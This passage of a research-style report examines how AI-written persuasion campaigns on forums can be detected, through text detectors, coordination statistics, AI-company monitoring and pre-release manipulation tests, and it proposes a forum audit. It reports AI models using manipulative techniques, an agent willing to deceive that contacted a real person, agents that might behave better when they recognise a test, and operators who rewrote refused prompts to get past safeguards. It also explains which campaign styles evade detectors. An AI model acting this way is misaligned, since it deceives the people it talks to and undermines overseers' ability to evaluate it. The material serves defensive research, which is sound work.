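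People who write formally may also be at risk of being wrongly flagged. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that GPTZero's scores tended to rise with the share of long words and academic vocabulary in a text, with correlations of about 0.3. These correlations do not show how many people the tool wrongly flags, but *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* found false positives among technical texts, whose limited vocabulary can resemble AI writing. An accountant who explains the swimming pool's finances might look more suspicious than a neighbour who just says she loves it.

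Members who use AI to edit their own words are a harder case, because tests define AI text differently. Desai and colleagues counted some human texts as AI prose after a light AI edit that typically changed 2% of the words. Pangram labels text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. A member who asks a chatbot to correct her grammar could therefore pass one test and fail the other, although the opinion and argument are hers.

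Trying to catch such editing also leads to more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays written before ChatGPT's release, and both rarely labelled an essay as AI. When the researchers also counted labels of "mixed" authorship and accepted less confident results, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold.

A false accusation can harm the whole discussion as well as the person accused. In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, one visible holdout made an AI persuader less effective. If moderators wrongly ban the one resident who keeps objecting to the sale, they make a planted majority more convincing. Clearing someone's name also takes time. Desai and colleagues recount that critics accused the eventual winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and that an inquiry later cleared the writer of misconduct.

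Checking comments with a general-purpose model can also threaten members' privacy. In Desai and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.2 was given only a comment and named the correct Reddit username for 31% of comments, and for 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in that community during the past year. A tool that a moderator uses only to check whether an AI wrote a comment could therefore also identify a member who had opened a second account to discuss an illness or a divorce.

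### What AI-written text can prove

Even a perfect detector of AI text could not distinguish covert persuasion from other uses of AI. Suppose that 10% of the forum's 9,900 genuine members use a chatbot to polish their posts, and that all 100 planted accounts use one too. The detector would flag 1,090 accounts, and only 9% of them would be planted.

Such use is plausible, because *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* found undisclosed AI text even in professional journalism. Marta, the resident from the first example, hides only her use of AI. A forum that bans undisclosed AI writing may have good reason to act against her, but the text does not show that she works for the developer.

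A text detector can also miss covert persuasion. If a person paid by the developer wrote all of the retired lifeguard's posts, the detector would correctly label them human. It tests only whether an AI wrote the text, so it cannot establish who directs the account or whether eight accounts have the same operator.

### Uses for a weak detector

A detector too unreliable to justify a ban can still help moderators decide which accounts to check first. In the example with a 5% false positive rate, checking the 585 flagged accounts for ten minutes each would take about 98 hours, compared with about 1,670 hours for all accounts on the forum. If the checks were accurate, moderators would find 90 of the 100 planted accounts.

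Human reviewers would need evidence that the detector had not already used. If they only reread the posts and were right 60% of the time, they would confirm 54 planted accounts and wrongly condemn 198 genuine ones. Planted accounts would then make up 21% of those condemned, compared with 15% of those the detector flagged. It would be more useful to check whether an account contradicts its own life story, or to look at what it posted before the argument about the pool began. Platform staff could also compare its claims with login records. Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against using their models for automatic bans and say that a person should review any case before punishment.

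A weak detector can also help moderators estimate how common planted accounts are, even when it cannot identify them individually. If they know that it catches 90% of planted accounts and flags 5% of genuine ones, they can calculate from 585 flagged accounts out of 10,000 that 1% are planted. But if it actually flagged 6% of genuine accounts, the total flagged would be 684, and a calculation that still assumed 5% would give a planted share of 2.2%, more than twice the real figure.

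Changes over time are easier to interpret, because a constant error rate affects every month equally. If the flagged share of active accounts doubled just before the council's vote on the pool, moderators would have a reason to investigate, although the increase might come from more residents using chatbots.

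## Tests of detecting coordination among accounts

Researchers compare accounts with one another to find out whether they have the same operator. In tests, their methods find groups that post often about the same thing but mostly miss groups that post rarely. Even a correct result means only that the accounts behave more alike than independent users would, as many activists and fans also do.

### From shared behaviour to a cluster

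Most methods follow the same five steps.

1. Choose a trace, which is some behaviour that accounts can have in common. It might be the links they post, the times at which they post, the members they reply to or the meaning of what they write.
2. Measure how similar every pair of accounts is on that trace. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior integrating evidence from multiple indicators*, count how often each account used each link, hashtag or reposted message, and give rare items more weight. On the town forum, two members who both link to an obscure blog would score higher than two who both link to the local newspaper.
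3. Work out how similar the two accounts would be if they acted independently. Silva and colleagues do this by shuffling the data, so that each account keeps its level of activity and each item keeps its popularity, but chance decides who posts what. The p-value is the share of shuffled comparisons that are at least as similar as the real pair.
4. Keep only the links between pairs with very low p-values.
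5. Look for clusters of accounts that have many links to one another, and read what they posted.

Similarity scores can mislead without the comparison with independent users. In data on a Cuban operation, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts whose hashtag use was about equally similar, at roughly 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Independent posting would produce that much similarity less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. Accounts that post hundreds of hashtags are bound to share many popular ones. A simple cut-off on similarity would treat both pairs as equally suspicious.

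### Links that arise by chance

A group of 1,000 accounts contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If a moderator tests every pair and keeps each link with a p-value below 0.001, about 500 links will remain by chance, assuming all the accounts and pairs are independent. If 20 of the accounts are planted and every pair of them meets that threshold, they add 190 links, so more than 70% of the links are still due to chance.

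Looking for clusters should solve this problem if the pairs are independent. Chance links would then be scattered, about one per account, and only about four accounts in 1,000 would have five or more, while each planted account has at least 19. But real pairs are not independent. One very active member can resemble dozens of others, and 30 swimmers who read the same club newsletter will share the same articles, so links between ordinary members also form clusters.

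A dense cluster on a network map is not by itself evidence of coordination. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) studied 26 past operations whose accounts a platform had identified, along with genuine control accounts, and tested seven traces, including hashtags, links and replies. With one of their methods of comparison, the theory predicted that detection would be hard or impossible for 31 combinations of operation and trace. In 28 of the 31, a search for tightly linked groups still found one that was significantly denser than chance. The group contained significantly more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would in only four combinations.

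The results also depend on what the analyst treats as chance. If the comparison assumes that people post at random times throughout the period in which they are active, some members will look coordinated only because they are online every evening. If the comparison instead preserves the burst of attention that a popular item receives, people who react to the same news no longer look coordinated, but many planted accounts don't either. Iannucci and colleagues predicted easy detection for 84% of the combinations with their loosest comparison and for 36% with the one that preserves bursts. With the burst-preserving comparison, half of the combinations had no measurable signal, partly because many items in the sample had only two users, which leaves almost nothing to compare.

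Analysts must also decide how close in time two posts have to be to count as coordinated. Panayiotou and colleagues (2026) report in *Setting the clock* that earlier studies used time windows ranging from seconds to weeks, with no agreed standard.

Small groups are harder to find than large ones. Iannucci and colleagues measure a group's signal as the average of −ln p − 1 over all its pairs, where p is the pair's p-value. For independent accounts the signal is 0. When k coordinated accounts are hidden among n, and k is fairly small, a fast search can reveal that the group exists once the signal exceeds roughly

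√n / (k − 1)

On a forum of 10,000 members, the signal must therefore exceed about 1.0 for 100 planted accounts and about 5.3 for 20. Equivalently, the geometric mean of the p-values within the group must fall to about 0.13 for 100 accounts and 0.002 for 20, compared with 0.37 for independent accounts. Below a lower limit, no method can work reliably, however much computing power the analyst has. The formula assumes that all members of the group are equally similar and that every pair can be compared, so it is only a rough guide to a real forum.

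### Tests on operations that platforms caught

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine operations, with more than 152,000 accounts in total. The best version had an average AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but results varied widely between operations. One Venezuelan operation scored almost 1.0 and the Cuban one 0.97, while one of the Iranian operations scored 0.34, which is worse than chance. In that case, the method usually rated genuine accounts as more suspicious than the operation's accounts.

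These scores cover only accounts that had posted enough of the relevant material to compare. That requirement excluded about half of the planted accounts and more than 96% of the genuine ones before the test.

Successful detection also depends on choosing the right trace. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, compared 20 methods on the same 26 operations as the 2026 study. Counting shared reposts failed on the Iranian campaigns, for example, while analysing hashtags and mentions worked well on campaigns that relied on text. Because investigators do not know in advance which trace a new operation will leave, the researchers built a method that analyses four traces separately and then looks for clusters that extend across them. It had the best average rank on a measure of how well the results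 would lead an analyst to planted groups.

The 2026 study found that combining traces helped much less than theory predicts. In theory, if a group is equally coordinated on four independent traces, the signal on each needs to be only half as strong. But in a typical operation, the average pair of accounts could be compared on only 1.34 of the seven traces, and different parts of an operation tended to use different traces. Combining them mixed the strongest signal with weaker ones. Combining traces is still sensible for someone who doesn't know which to check, but a single well-chosen trace often worked better.

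The most successful single test in the 2026 study used the timing of reposts. Its median F1 score was 0.62 out of 1, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 20 earlier methods. However, Iannucci and colleagues gave their method the number of planted accounts, which a moderator would not know.

A deeper problem with all these tests is that they count an account as planted only if a platform caught it. In the 2026 study, the crudest comparisons, which do not account for daily routines or viral news, were the best at recovering the planted accounts. Those accounts had evidently not blended in with other users' ordinary activity. Operations that did blend in may never have been caught, and so would be missing from the collection. The planted accounts may also have looked more unusual than they were because the study sampled at most 100 posts from each control account, all from the dates when the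 operation was active. Either explanation suggests that the scores overstate how well the tests would detect a careful operator.

### TeleTwin and campaigns that never repeat a message

Researchers can avoid relying on platforms' labels by planting the accounts themselves. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, did this without publishing anything. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service, covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. They then inserted 5, 10 or 20 invented channels into copies of the data.

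A language model wrote everything these channels published. Each channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. In most tests, it also published four posts a day promoting a fictional story, such as one about an invented relief group diverting aid. The researchers varied the wording, the timing, the number of channels and whether the posts contained a link. They generated each of 20 versions of the campaign three times and tested five detectors that used only public posts.

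| Trace | Campaign that suits the detector | AUC | Campaign that does not | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | All channels copy the same post | Perfect | Each channel rewords it | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Posting times | All post within five minutes | 0.95 to 0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Shared links | Posts carry the same link | Perfect | Posts carry no link | No better than chance |
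| Similar wording | Reworded posts that share distinctive names | 0.86 to 0.93 | Vague claims with no distinctive names | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague post a day | 0.87 to 0.94 |

Investigators have traditionally relied on the first three traces, but language models remove the need for copied text at almost no cost. Meaning is harder to disguise because the accounts must still promote the same idea. The detector for meaning converts each post into a list of numbers representing its content, so it can match posts that share no words. It found campaigns that mixed Russian and English as easily as those in one language.

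Coordination may also still be detectable from which posts accounts promote. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, campaign agents were not told to reshare the same posts or express similar ideas, but those that knew who their teammates were did both more than those that knew only their goal.

The detector for meaning did much worse on quiet campaigns than expected from its AUC. When ten planted channels each published one vague campaign post a day, the detector's list of the ten most suspicious channels contained one of them on average. When each channel also restated the claim in its own voice, three such lists contained one planted channel in total. To catch eight of the ten, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the genuine channels, or about 32 of 195. For campaigns with four posts a day, it had to flag at most 0.3%. The researchers set these thresholds knowing which channels were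 planted, so a real investigator would probably do worse.

False alarms were more common for some political groups than for others. In the hardest test, the detector flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The detector of similar wording, however, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) during the Iran–Israel war. Channels that relay the same news sources were most at risk of false alarms. A moderator who lowers the threshold to catch a subtle campaign could therefore wrongly accuse much of one side in a dispute.

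The same study includes a simulation, also called TeleTwin, in which a language model ran 100 channels based on real ones and reacted to real news. When the researchers added campaign channels to this simulated Telegram, every detector failed. The meaning-based detector had an AUC of about 0.6, and catching 80% of the planted channels meant also flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 genuine ones. The detectors failed mainly because the simulated genuine channels sounded alike, though the planted channels also published more cover posts than before. Even with no campaign present, the simulated genuine channels had a typical coordination score about 40 times that of the real channels.

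A simulated community can thus be a poor place to test a detector, although Schroeder and colleagues recommend simulation for that purpose. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that campaigns could stand out less on real platforms too if more people let AI write their posts, because real users' messages would then resemble one another more. No test has yet measured this effect outside a simulation.

The tests on real data are the best available evidence of how these detectors handle AI-written campaigns, but the data do not closely resemble activity on a town forum. Telegram channels broadcast to subscribers, and the planted ones published at least 11 posts a day, while a forum member may write that many in a month. The planted channels also had only two weeks of history, but a real operator might use accounts that are years old.

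### Activists, fans and persuaded members

Fans of a singer may agree to post the same hashtag at eight o'clock, and activists may share a list of talking points. A detector that links their accounts is correct, because they are coordinating. Other genuine users resemble one another without any agreement. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not account for topics or communities, so the overlap it finds may reflect shared interests.

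Detectors can also mistake people who have been persuaded for planted accounts. In some of the TeleTwin simulations, a few genuine channels followed the planted ones. Between 10 and 15 genuine channels in each run then repeated the campaign's claims in their own posts, and the detector wrongly flagged several of them. On the pool forum, a resident who comes to support the sale after reading the planted posts might start to sound like them, and banning her would punish someone the operator had deceived.

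One proposed way to tell directed groups from genuine ones is to compare the suspected accounts with a suitable group of genuine users. Pantè and colleagues, cited by Iannucci and colleagues, re-examined claims that different countries' influence operations had coordinated with each other, and found that the statistical evidence disappeared once they included genuine control accounts. For the pool dispute, a good comparison would be another local campaign whose members are known, such as one to save the library. A random sample of members who rarely discuss politics would make any campaigners look suspicious.

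Another proposal, from Antonakaki and Ioannidis, is to examine how the similarity developed by looking at each account's history, its position in the network over time and the direction of influence. A persuaded member should start repeating a claim after encountering it, while planted accounts may introduce it at about the same time without having learned it from one another in public. This seems reasonable, but the TeleTwin tests did not include it. The method could also fail when genuine members all learn of something from a source outside the forum, such as a leaflet or a council meeting.

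None of these methods can establish who directed the posts. In the first section's example, eight residents post under their own names from a single brief without disclosing it. Their posts might look exactly like those of eight sincere neighbours who had met to discuss the sale, or of eight personas run by the developer. The three cases differ in their private messages, payments and login records, which do not appear in public posts.

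### Whether a detected group changed what spread

A large coordinated group can have very little influence outside its own accounts. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated accounts on Japanese-language X. The platform had suspended almost 97% of them by the time the researchers checked. The accounts often mentioned outsiders, but most of the reactions they received came from within the network. Political claims made up only 0.038% of their posts, so the study is mainly evidence about commercial spam.

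Researchers can estimate how much a coordinated group helped a post spread by reconstructing how it travelled between users. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) count the other users who reposted a message directly from a coordinated account. They divide this count by the most users that the same number of accounts could have reached from the best possible positions. If four users reposted directly from three coordinated accounts, and 40 would have done so from three perfectly placed accounts, the ratio is 10%.

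Di Marco and colleagues applied this method to 4,116 chains of reposts from the 2019 British election. In the larger chains, the ratio was often around 10%, so the coordinated accounts achieved much less than they could have. The researchers had to guess part of each route, because Twitter's data records every repost as coming directly from the original author. A detection method had labelled the accounts as coordinated, and the data do not show whether they were fake.

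For operations that a platform had identified, the researchers used a simulation instead. They assumed that whenever an account spread a message, each connected account had a 30% chance of spreading it further. They compared the reach of messages starting from the planted accounts with that of messages starting from the same number of highly central accounts. In most of the Iranian campaigns and in the Ecuadorian one, the planted accounts reached more people than the central accounts. In Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns, they generally reached fewer.

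This result describes how well the planted accounts were placed, not what they achieved. The 30% chance is an assumption, although other values gave similar patterns. The networks contained only the operation's accounts and a sample of users who had discussed similar topics, so they left out most of the people who might have ignored the message.

Neither method shows what would have happened without the group. A resident who reposts an article from a planted account might have seen it an hour later in a neighbour's post. A platform could measure the group's effect by discarding its votes and reposts on a randomly chosen half of the posts the group promotes. If genuine members then shared those posts 100 times on average and the other posts 150 times, the group's support would have increased sharing by half. Muchnik and colleagues used the same logic when they gave randomly chosen comments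 a false first vote.

Even that experiment would not measure belief, because people can share a post to mock it, and a post can convince people who never share it. Planted accounts could double the number of people who read an article about the pool without changing any reader's mind.

### What a moderator can check without platform logs

Moderators can see what members post, when they post it and whom they answer, even without login records or a list of who cast each vote. The TeleTwin detectors used no private data, so the same kinds of comparison are possible on a forum if the accounts have posted enough.

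Starting with a small group of accounts makes coordination easier to detect. Comparing all 10,000 members of the forum would involve almost 50 million pairs, and a threshold of one in a thousand would produce about 50,000 links by chance. If only 200 members have posted about the pool, there are 19,900 pairs and about 20 chance links. A weaker signal is also enough, because by the formula above, the typical p-value among 20 planted accounts would have to fall only to about 0.17 instead of 0.002. The calculation holds only if moderators choose the 200 by a rule they set in advance, such as everyone who commented in certain threads, and don't pick members who already look suspicious.

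Moderators can then test any suspicion on new posts. Suppose eight accounts seem to be linked in March. In April, the moderators need to check only the 28 pairs among those eight, and would expect about 0.03 links by chance. If most of the pairs are linked again, coincidence is a poor explanation, but shared interests could still easily explain the links. The moderators should therefore run the same test on people known to be genuine, preferably on both sides of the argument. If members of the swimming club who oppose the sale are just as similar to one another, the test gives no reason to single out the eight.

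The accounts' histories can also contain evidence of coordination. Two supposed strangers might describe the same invented career, or several accounts might join around the same time and discuss only the pool. Moderators can also ask the members whether they are working together. Genuine campaigners may be happy to say so, which would resolve the matter if the forum's rules require only disclosure. A denial proves nothing, because an operator can have a persona deny it.

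Together, these checks can show that a group of accounts is unusually similar, that the similarity persists and that ordinary campaigners on the same forum do not share it. This evidence justifies closer attention or asking the platform to examine the accounts' logins. It does not prove that one person controls the accounts or that an AI writes their posts, and it would be weak grounds for a ban by itself.

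Finding no suspicious cluster is even less informative. Eight accounts that each comment once a week give a moderator very little to compare, and the TeleTwin results suggest that even daily posts may not be enough. If the accounts mainly vote, there may be nothing to compare.

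## What AI companies can see, and tests of models before release

Public posts cannot establish who directs an account, but the company whose model wrote them may have a record of the operator's instructions. AI companies use these records to find active operations. They also test new models before release to estimate how useful the models would be to an operator. Monitoring works only when the company runs the model itself. The main published pre-release test covers persuasion and manipulation in private conversations, but not the use of false identities in a community.

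### Records that platforms lack

When someone uses a service such as ChatGPT or Claude, the company receives each request, any uploaded files and the model's reply. Suppose the developer who wants the swimming pool's land asks a chatbot for eight comments in favour of the sale, each in the voice of a different resident. Forum members would see comments that seem to come from eight neighbours, but the AI company would have a record of one customer getting all eight drafts from a single request.

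| Evidence | Moderator | Platform | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published posts | Yes | Yes | Only if it searches for them |
| Logins and devices of the posting accounts | No | Yes | No |
| Instructions behind the posts | No | No | Yes, if its model wrote them |
| Who saw the posts | No | Often | No |

Operators also expose their internal documents to AI companies when they use the companies' models. According to OpenAI, the people behind the campaign against American data centres asked ChatGPT to write and polish their work reports. The reports described the operation's aims, the personas it needed and its plans for keeping accounts running despite enforcement by platforms. Anthropic found that some operators had reused files of instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Such files could help investigators link customer accounts, since unrelated customers are unlikely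 to give a model the same long document.

Refused requests can also be useful evidence. Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The operator of the Malaysian platform negotiated milder wording after refusals. A refusal may therefore change an operator's approach without stopping the operation, but repeated attempts to reword a refused request give the company a reason to examine the account.

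### From one account to a network

An investigation can begin with an AI company's own detection systems or with a tip. Anthropic's systems found the Malaysian platform, while the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner alerted the company to the radio operation in the Central African Republic. In a fraud case, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits a lead from WhatsApp.

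Investigators can then search for the model's text online. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces an example from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), in which six X accounts posted text from a batch of comments that one ChatGPT account had generated. A match is much stronger evidence than a text detector's score, because the company has the original drafts and doesn't have to infer authorship from style. Matching works best for distinctive wording, because many people could write "Sell the pool" independently.

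AI companies can also search technical records. The French firm LKM ran about 70 fake news sites that looked independent, but they shared hosting behind a single deployment, which Anthropic connected to one customer account.

Links based on behaviour are weaker. OpenAI connected the second Chinese campaign, on tariffs and technology, to accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI's models did not appear to have written any of those accounts' posts. But the accounts had repeatedly reposted the campaign's material, and accounts from both groups, created in late 2025 and with few or no followers, had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. Fans and activists also repost one another, so the argument depends on several signs occurring together, and OpenAI calls the connection only likely. X had apparently suspended the accounts independently, which supports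 the view that they were fake but not that they had the same operator.

Investigators may document a network well and still not learn who ordered the work. OpenAI could not establish which institution the tariff campaign's operators belonged to. One of the campaign's accounts had posted images used in an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI did not consider this enough to prove a connection.

Companies share their findings as indicators, such as account names, web domains and technical identifiers, which help others recognise the same operation. For the LKM network, Anthropic published the identifier of the shared deployment and a sample of the sites, and made the full list available separately. A platform can check such indicators against records the AI company does not have.

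If an AI company gives the pool forum's host the names of six accounts that posted its model's text, the host might find that all six used the same device, along with ten other accounts whose posts a person had written. It might instead find that the six had nothing in common, which would suggest that real residents had copied a comment they liked. The host can therefore use its records to check the AI company's conclusion as well as to find more accounts. Anthropic does not report what platforms found when they checked LKM's accounts.

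### What monitoring misses

Many requests from operators look ordinary. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. As with detectors on a forum, most flagged accounts could belong to innocent people because operators are rare. If 1,000 of a company's 100 million users ran covert operations, a system that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one innocent user in 10,000 would flag 900 operators and about 10,000 innocent people.

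To tell covert operators from other users, staff might have to read private requests from thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. Some of them may be political exiles who write under false names to protect their relatives, which can look very much like an influence operation. A company could examine only the accounts with several independent warning signs. This would protect more innocent users but miss operators who leave only one sign.

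AI companies cannot monitor openly released models that operators run on their own machines. OpenAI reports that China's strategy of "cyber special operations" emphasises using Chinese models in this way. Other operators divide their work among several companies' tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) found that a Russian operation had also tried to use other companies' tools to make videos. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and probably took the image prompts that Claude wrote to another company's model. Each company may then have too little information to recognise the operation, which is a practical reason for companies to share indicators.

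The companies also decide which accounts to investigate and which findings to publish. Outsiders can check the published posts and websites, but they can't see the private requests that connect this material to a customer or tell how many innocent users a company banned. Independent reporting sometimes helps. For example, All Eyes on Wagner confirmed the identities of people involved in the Central African operation.

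### Ability, willingness and false identity

Because a company cannot monitor a model that people have downloaded, it needs to understand the risks before release. Tests can measure how well a model persuades people, how often it attempts harmful persuasion, and whether it deceives people about its identity. Researchers often call how frequently a model behaves in a certain way its "propensity", a term that does not imply the model has intentions like a person's.

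Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind separately measured the ability and willingness of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model to manipulate people. They gave the model a hidden goal of promoting one side of an issue. In one version, they told it to use manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it the goal without that instruction and told it not to deceive people or invent information.

Another language model then checked every reply on public policy for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version with explicit instructions and 8.8% of replies from the version without them. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour on public policy. The explicit instructions produced more of one kind of belief change in finance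 and in health, but the researchers did not count techniques in those conversations.

The two groups' experiences may have differed less than these percentages suggest. Each conversation included at least five replies, and if the techniques occurred at random, about 84% of participants in the first group and 37% in the second would have seen at least one over five replies. Manipulation may also be unnecessary when a model can supply plenty of facts, since doing so was the most persuasive tactic in the larger trials.

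Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging other people and casting doubt on a participant's surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. A model might appeal to fear because a participant is already resisting, in which case the appeal would not be why the persuasion failed.

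Results for participants in India also differed significantly from those for participants in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The model used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones, so a company that tests only simulated conversations could misjudge how its model treats people.

The eight techniques do not include using a false identity, so a model that posed as a retired lifeguard and accurately quoted the council's accounts could score zero for manipulation. The experiment also could not show whether participants would believe the lifeguard, because they knew they were talking to a model.

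A test of identity deception could give the model a persona and have people ask it, more and more directly, whether it is human. Researchers would count how often the model admitted to being an AI, denied it or avoided the question. They would need to run the test both with and without instructions to hide that it is an AI. The first version measures whether the model obeys a dishonest operator, and the second whether it deceives people on its own.

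AI agents need a further test because they may be able to create identities as well as claim them. Researchers could give an agent a task that is easier with several accounts and record whether it tries to open extra ones. The agent in the AISI evaluation was willing to deceive in this way but failed to persuade its target.

A good result on one measure doesn't show that a model is safe on the others. A model that always admits to being an AI may still be very persuasive, since AI labels made almost no difference to persuasiveness in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. A model that refuses to manipulate anyone during a test may do it well once an operator has removed its safeguards.

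### OpenAI's forum test and the companies' thresholds

OpenAI's offline test based on r/changemyview, which the forum's moderators preferred to the Zurich experiment, measured only the models' ability to write persuasive replies. Human raters scored how persuasive replies from the models and from real members seemed, not whether the replies changed their own minds. In reports on its o1 and o3-mini models, from late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI estimated that a model's reply would be rated more persuasive than a human one roughly 80% to 90% of the time.

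At that time, persuasion was one of the risks covered by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying it would deal with the risk through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The company therefore relies more on monitoring, which has the gaps described above. Anthropic's equivalent policy, as it stood in 2025, set thresholds for help with weapons and for automated AI research, but none for persuasion.

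Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The current version is in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says research on the subject is at an early stage.

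Google DeepMind sets an alert level lower than the threshold, to give warning before a model reaches the threshold. If a model reaches the alert level, the company assesses how close the model is to the threshold and plans a response, which normally includes additional safeguards. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and have it approved internally before release.

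King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, confirms that these tests are based on the studies by Akbulut and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro changed participants' beliefs and behaviour, but Google's safety report concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, which also requires severe harm. King warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

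Outsiders would struggle to check such a decision because the framework does not give a number for a "substantial" change. If a model reaches the alert level but still seems far from the threshold, the company can raise the alert level. In judging the remaining risk, it can also consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected. That comparison is reasonable if an operator could use another model instead, but each company's standard may then fall as its competitors' models improve. A blog commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, argues that the framework relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

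### The European code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to naming covert persuasion as a risk. Its definition of harmful manipulation mentions multi-turn conversations and people who are unaware of the influence or cannot reasonably detect it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that harmful manipulation is one of four risks developers must always assess.

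This duty applies only to companies that sign the safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's chairs describe the code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the European market.

The code treats a model's ability to manipulate and its tendency to do so as separate sources of risk. It requires companies to test models as thoroughly as a realistic misuser would. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, extra training made a small model about as persuasive as a much larger one, so a company that tested only the standard version with simple instructions could greatly underestimate what an operator could achieve. Companies must also test whether their safeguards survive deliberate attacks.

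However, the code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, as long as it justifies the decision. The code's definition of harmful manipulation concerns attempts to influence large populations or powerful decision-makers, so a campaign on one town's forum might not count. The signatories are still discussing how to apply it. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories has examined how companies should identify scenarios of harmful manipulation.

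### An audit in a closed forum

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that studying conversations between one person and one model only partly addresses the manipulation of groups. King says that Google DeepMind plans to study how agents' capabilities affect manipulation. Researchers could investigate both by placing an AI agent in a private forum with people who have agreed to take part.

Participants would discuss a real but low-stakes local question for two weeks. Before joining, they would learn that some members might be AI agents with hidden aims, but not which ones. The warning would probably make them more suspicious than ordinary forum members, so the audit might underestimate the agents' influence. The agents would have no internet access outside the forum, because the AISI agent used its access to contact a real person. They could not claim to be doctors or victims of abuse.

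The organisers would randomly assign whole groups to one of three conditions:

- In the control condition, the agent poses as a resident and posts as often as the other agents do, but does not promote either side.
- In the open condition, the agent argues for one side, and its profile says that it is an AI and names its operator.
- In the hidden condition, the agent argues for the same side while posing as an independent resident.

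Comparing the hidden and control conditions would measure the effect of the campaign. A control group without an agent would be less useful, because an extra active member can change a discussion even without taking sides. Comparing the hidden and open conditions would measure the effect of concealing both the AI and its operator. If the open condition only labeled the agent as AI, the comparison would not measure the effect of concealing the operator. A later round could use eight agents instead of one to study synthetic consensus.

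The audit would need many groups, because members of the same forum influence one another. Suppose each group has 25 people, opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, and 5% of the variation in opinion is between groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two conditions, the organisers would need about 35 groups in each. That is 105 groups and about 2,600 people, roughly a quarter of the number in the studies by Akbulut and colleagues. If participants were independent, fewer than half as many people would be enough.

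The organisers would log:

- all instructions to the agent, and everything it wrote, including unpublished drafts;
- its votes, private messages and any attempt to open another account;
- which participants saw each post;
- participants' private opinions before the discussion, at the end of it and a month later;
- which members they believed to be AI, and how confident they were.

An independent body should hold the logs, so that the company cannot leave out unfavourable runs. It should also publish the criteria for failing before the audit begins. The limits below are examples, and a community might reasonably choose stricter ones.

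| Measure | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|
| Identity deception | Without instructions to deceive, the agent denies being an AI or tries to open a second account, even once |
| Willingness | The released version agrees to pose as an independent resident or to use manipulative techniques in more than 1% of attempts |
| Ability | The hidden agent moves average opinion at least 5 points further than the control agent |

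A result below a limit would not always be a pass, because the true value could still be above the limit. With 35 groups in each condition, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points, so the organisers could rule out a 5-point effect if they measured a shift of 1 point, but not if they measured 2. Similarly, if the agent never denied being an AI in 300 independent trials, the true rate of denial could still be as high as 1%.

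If the released version refused to pose as a resident, it would pass that part of the willingness test. The organisers would then need a version without safeguards to run the hidden condition and measure ability. They would need to test both versions to learn whether the safeguards work and what an operator could do after removing them.

An agent might also behave better because it recognises the audit as a test. The European code requires companies to minimise this kind of deception. The organisers could make the forum's software and conversations as ordinary as possible and search the logs for signs that the agent had identified the test. Good behaviour in runs with such signs should not count towards a pass.

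## Disclosure rules, identity checks and outside access to platform data

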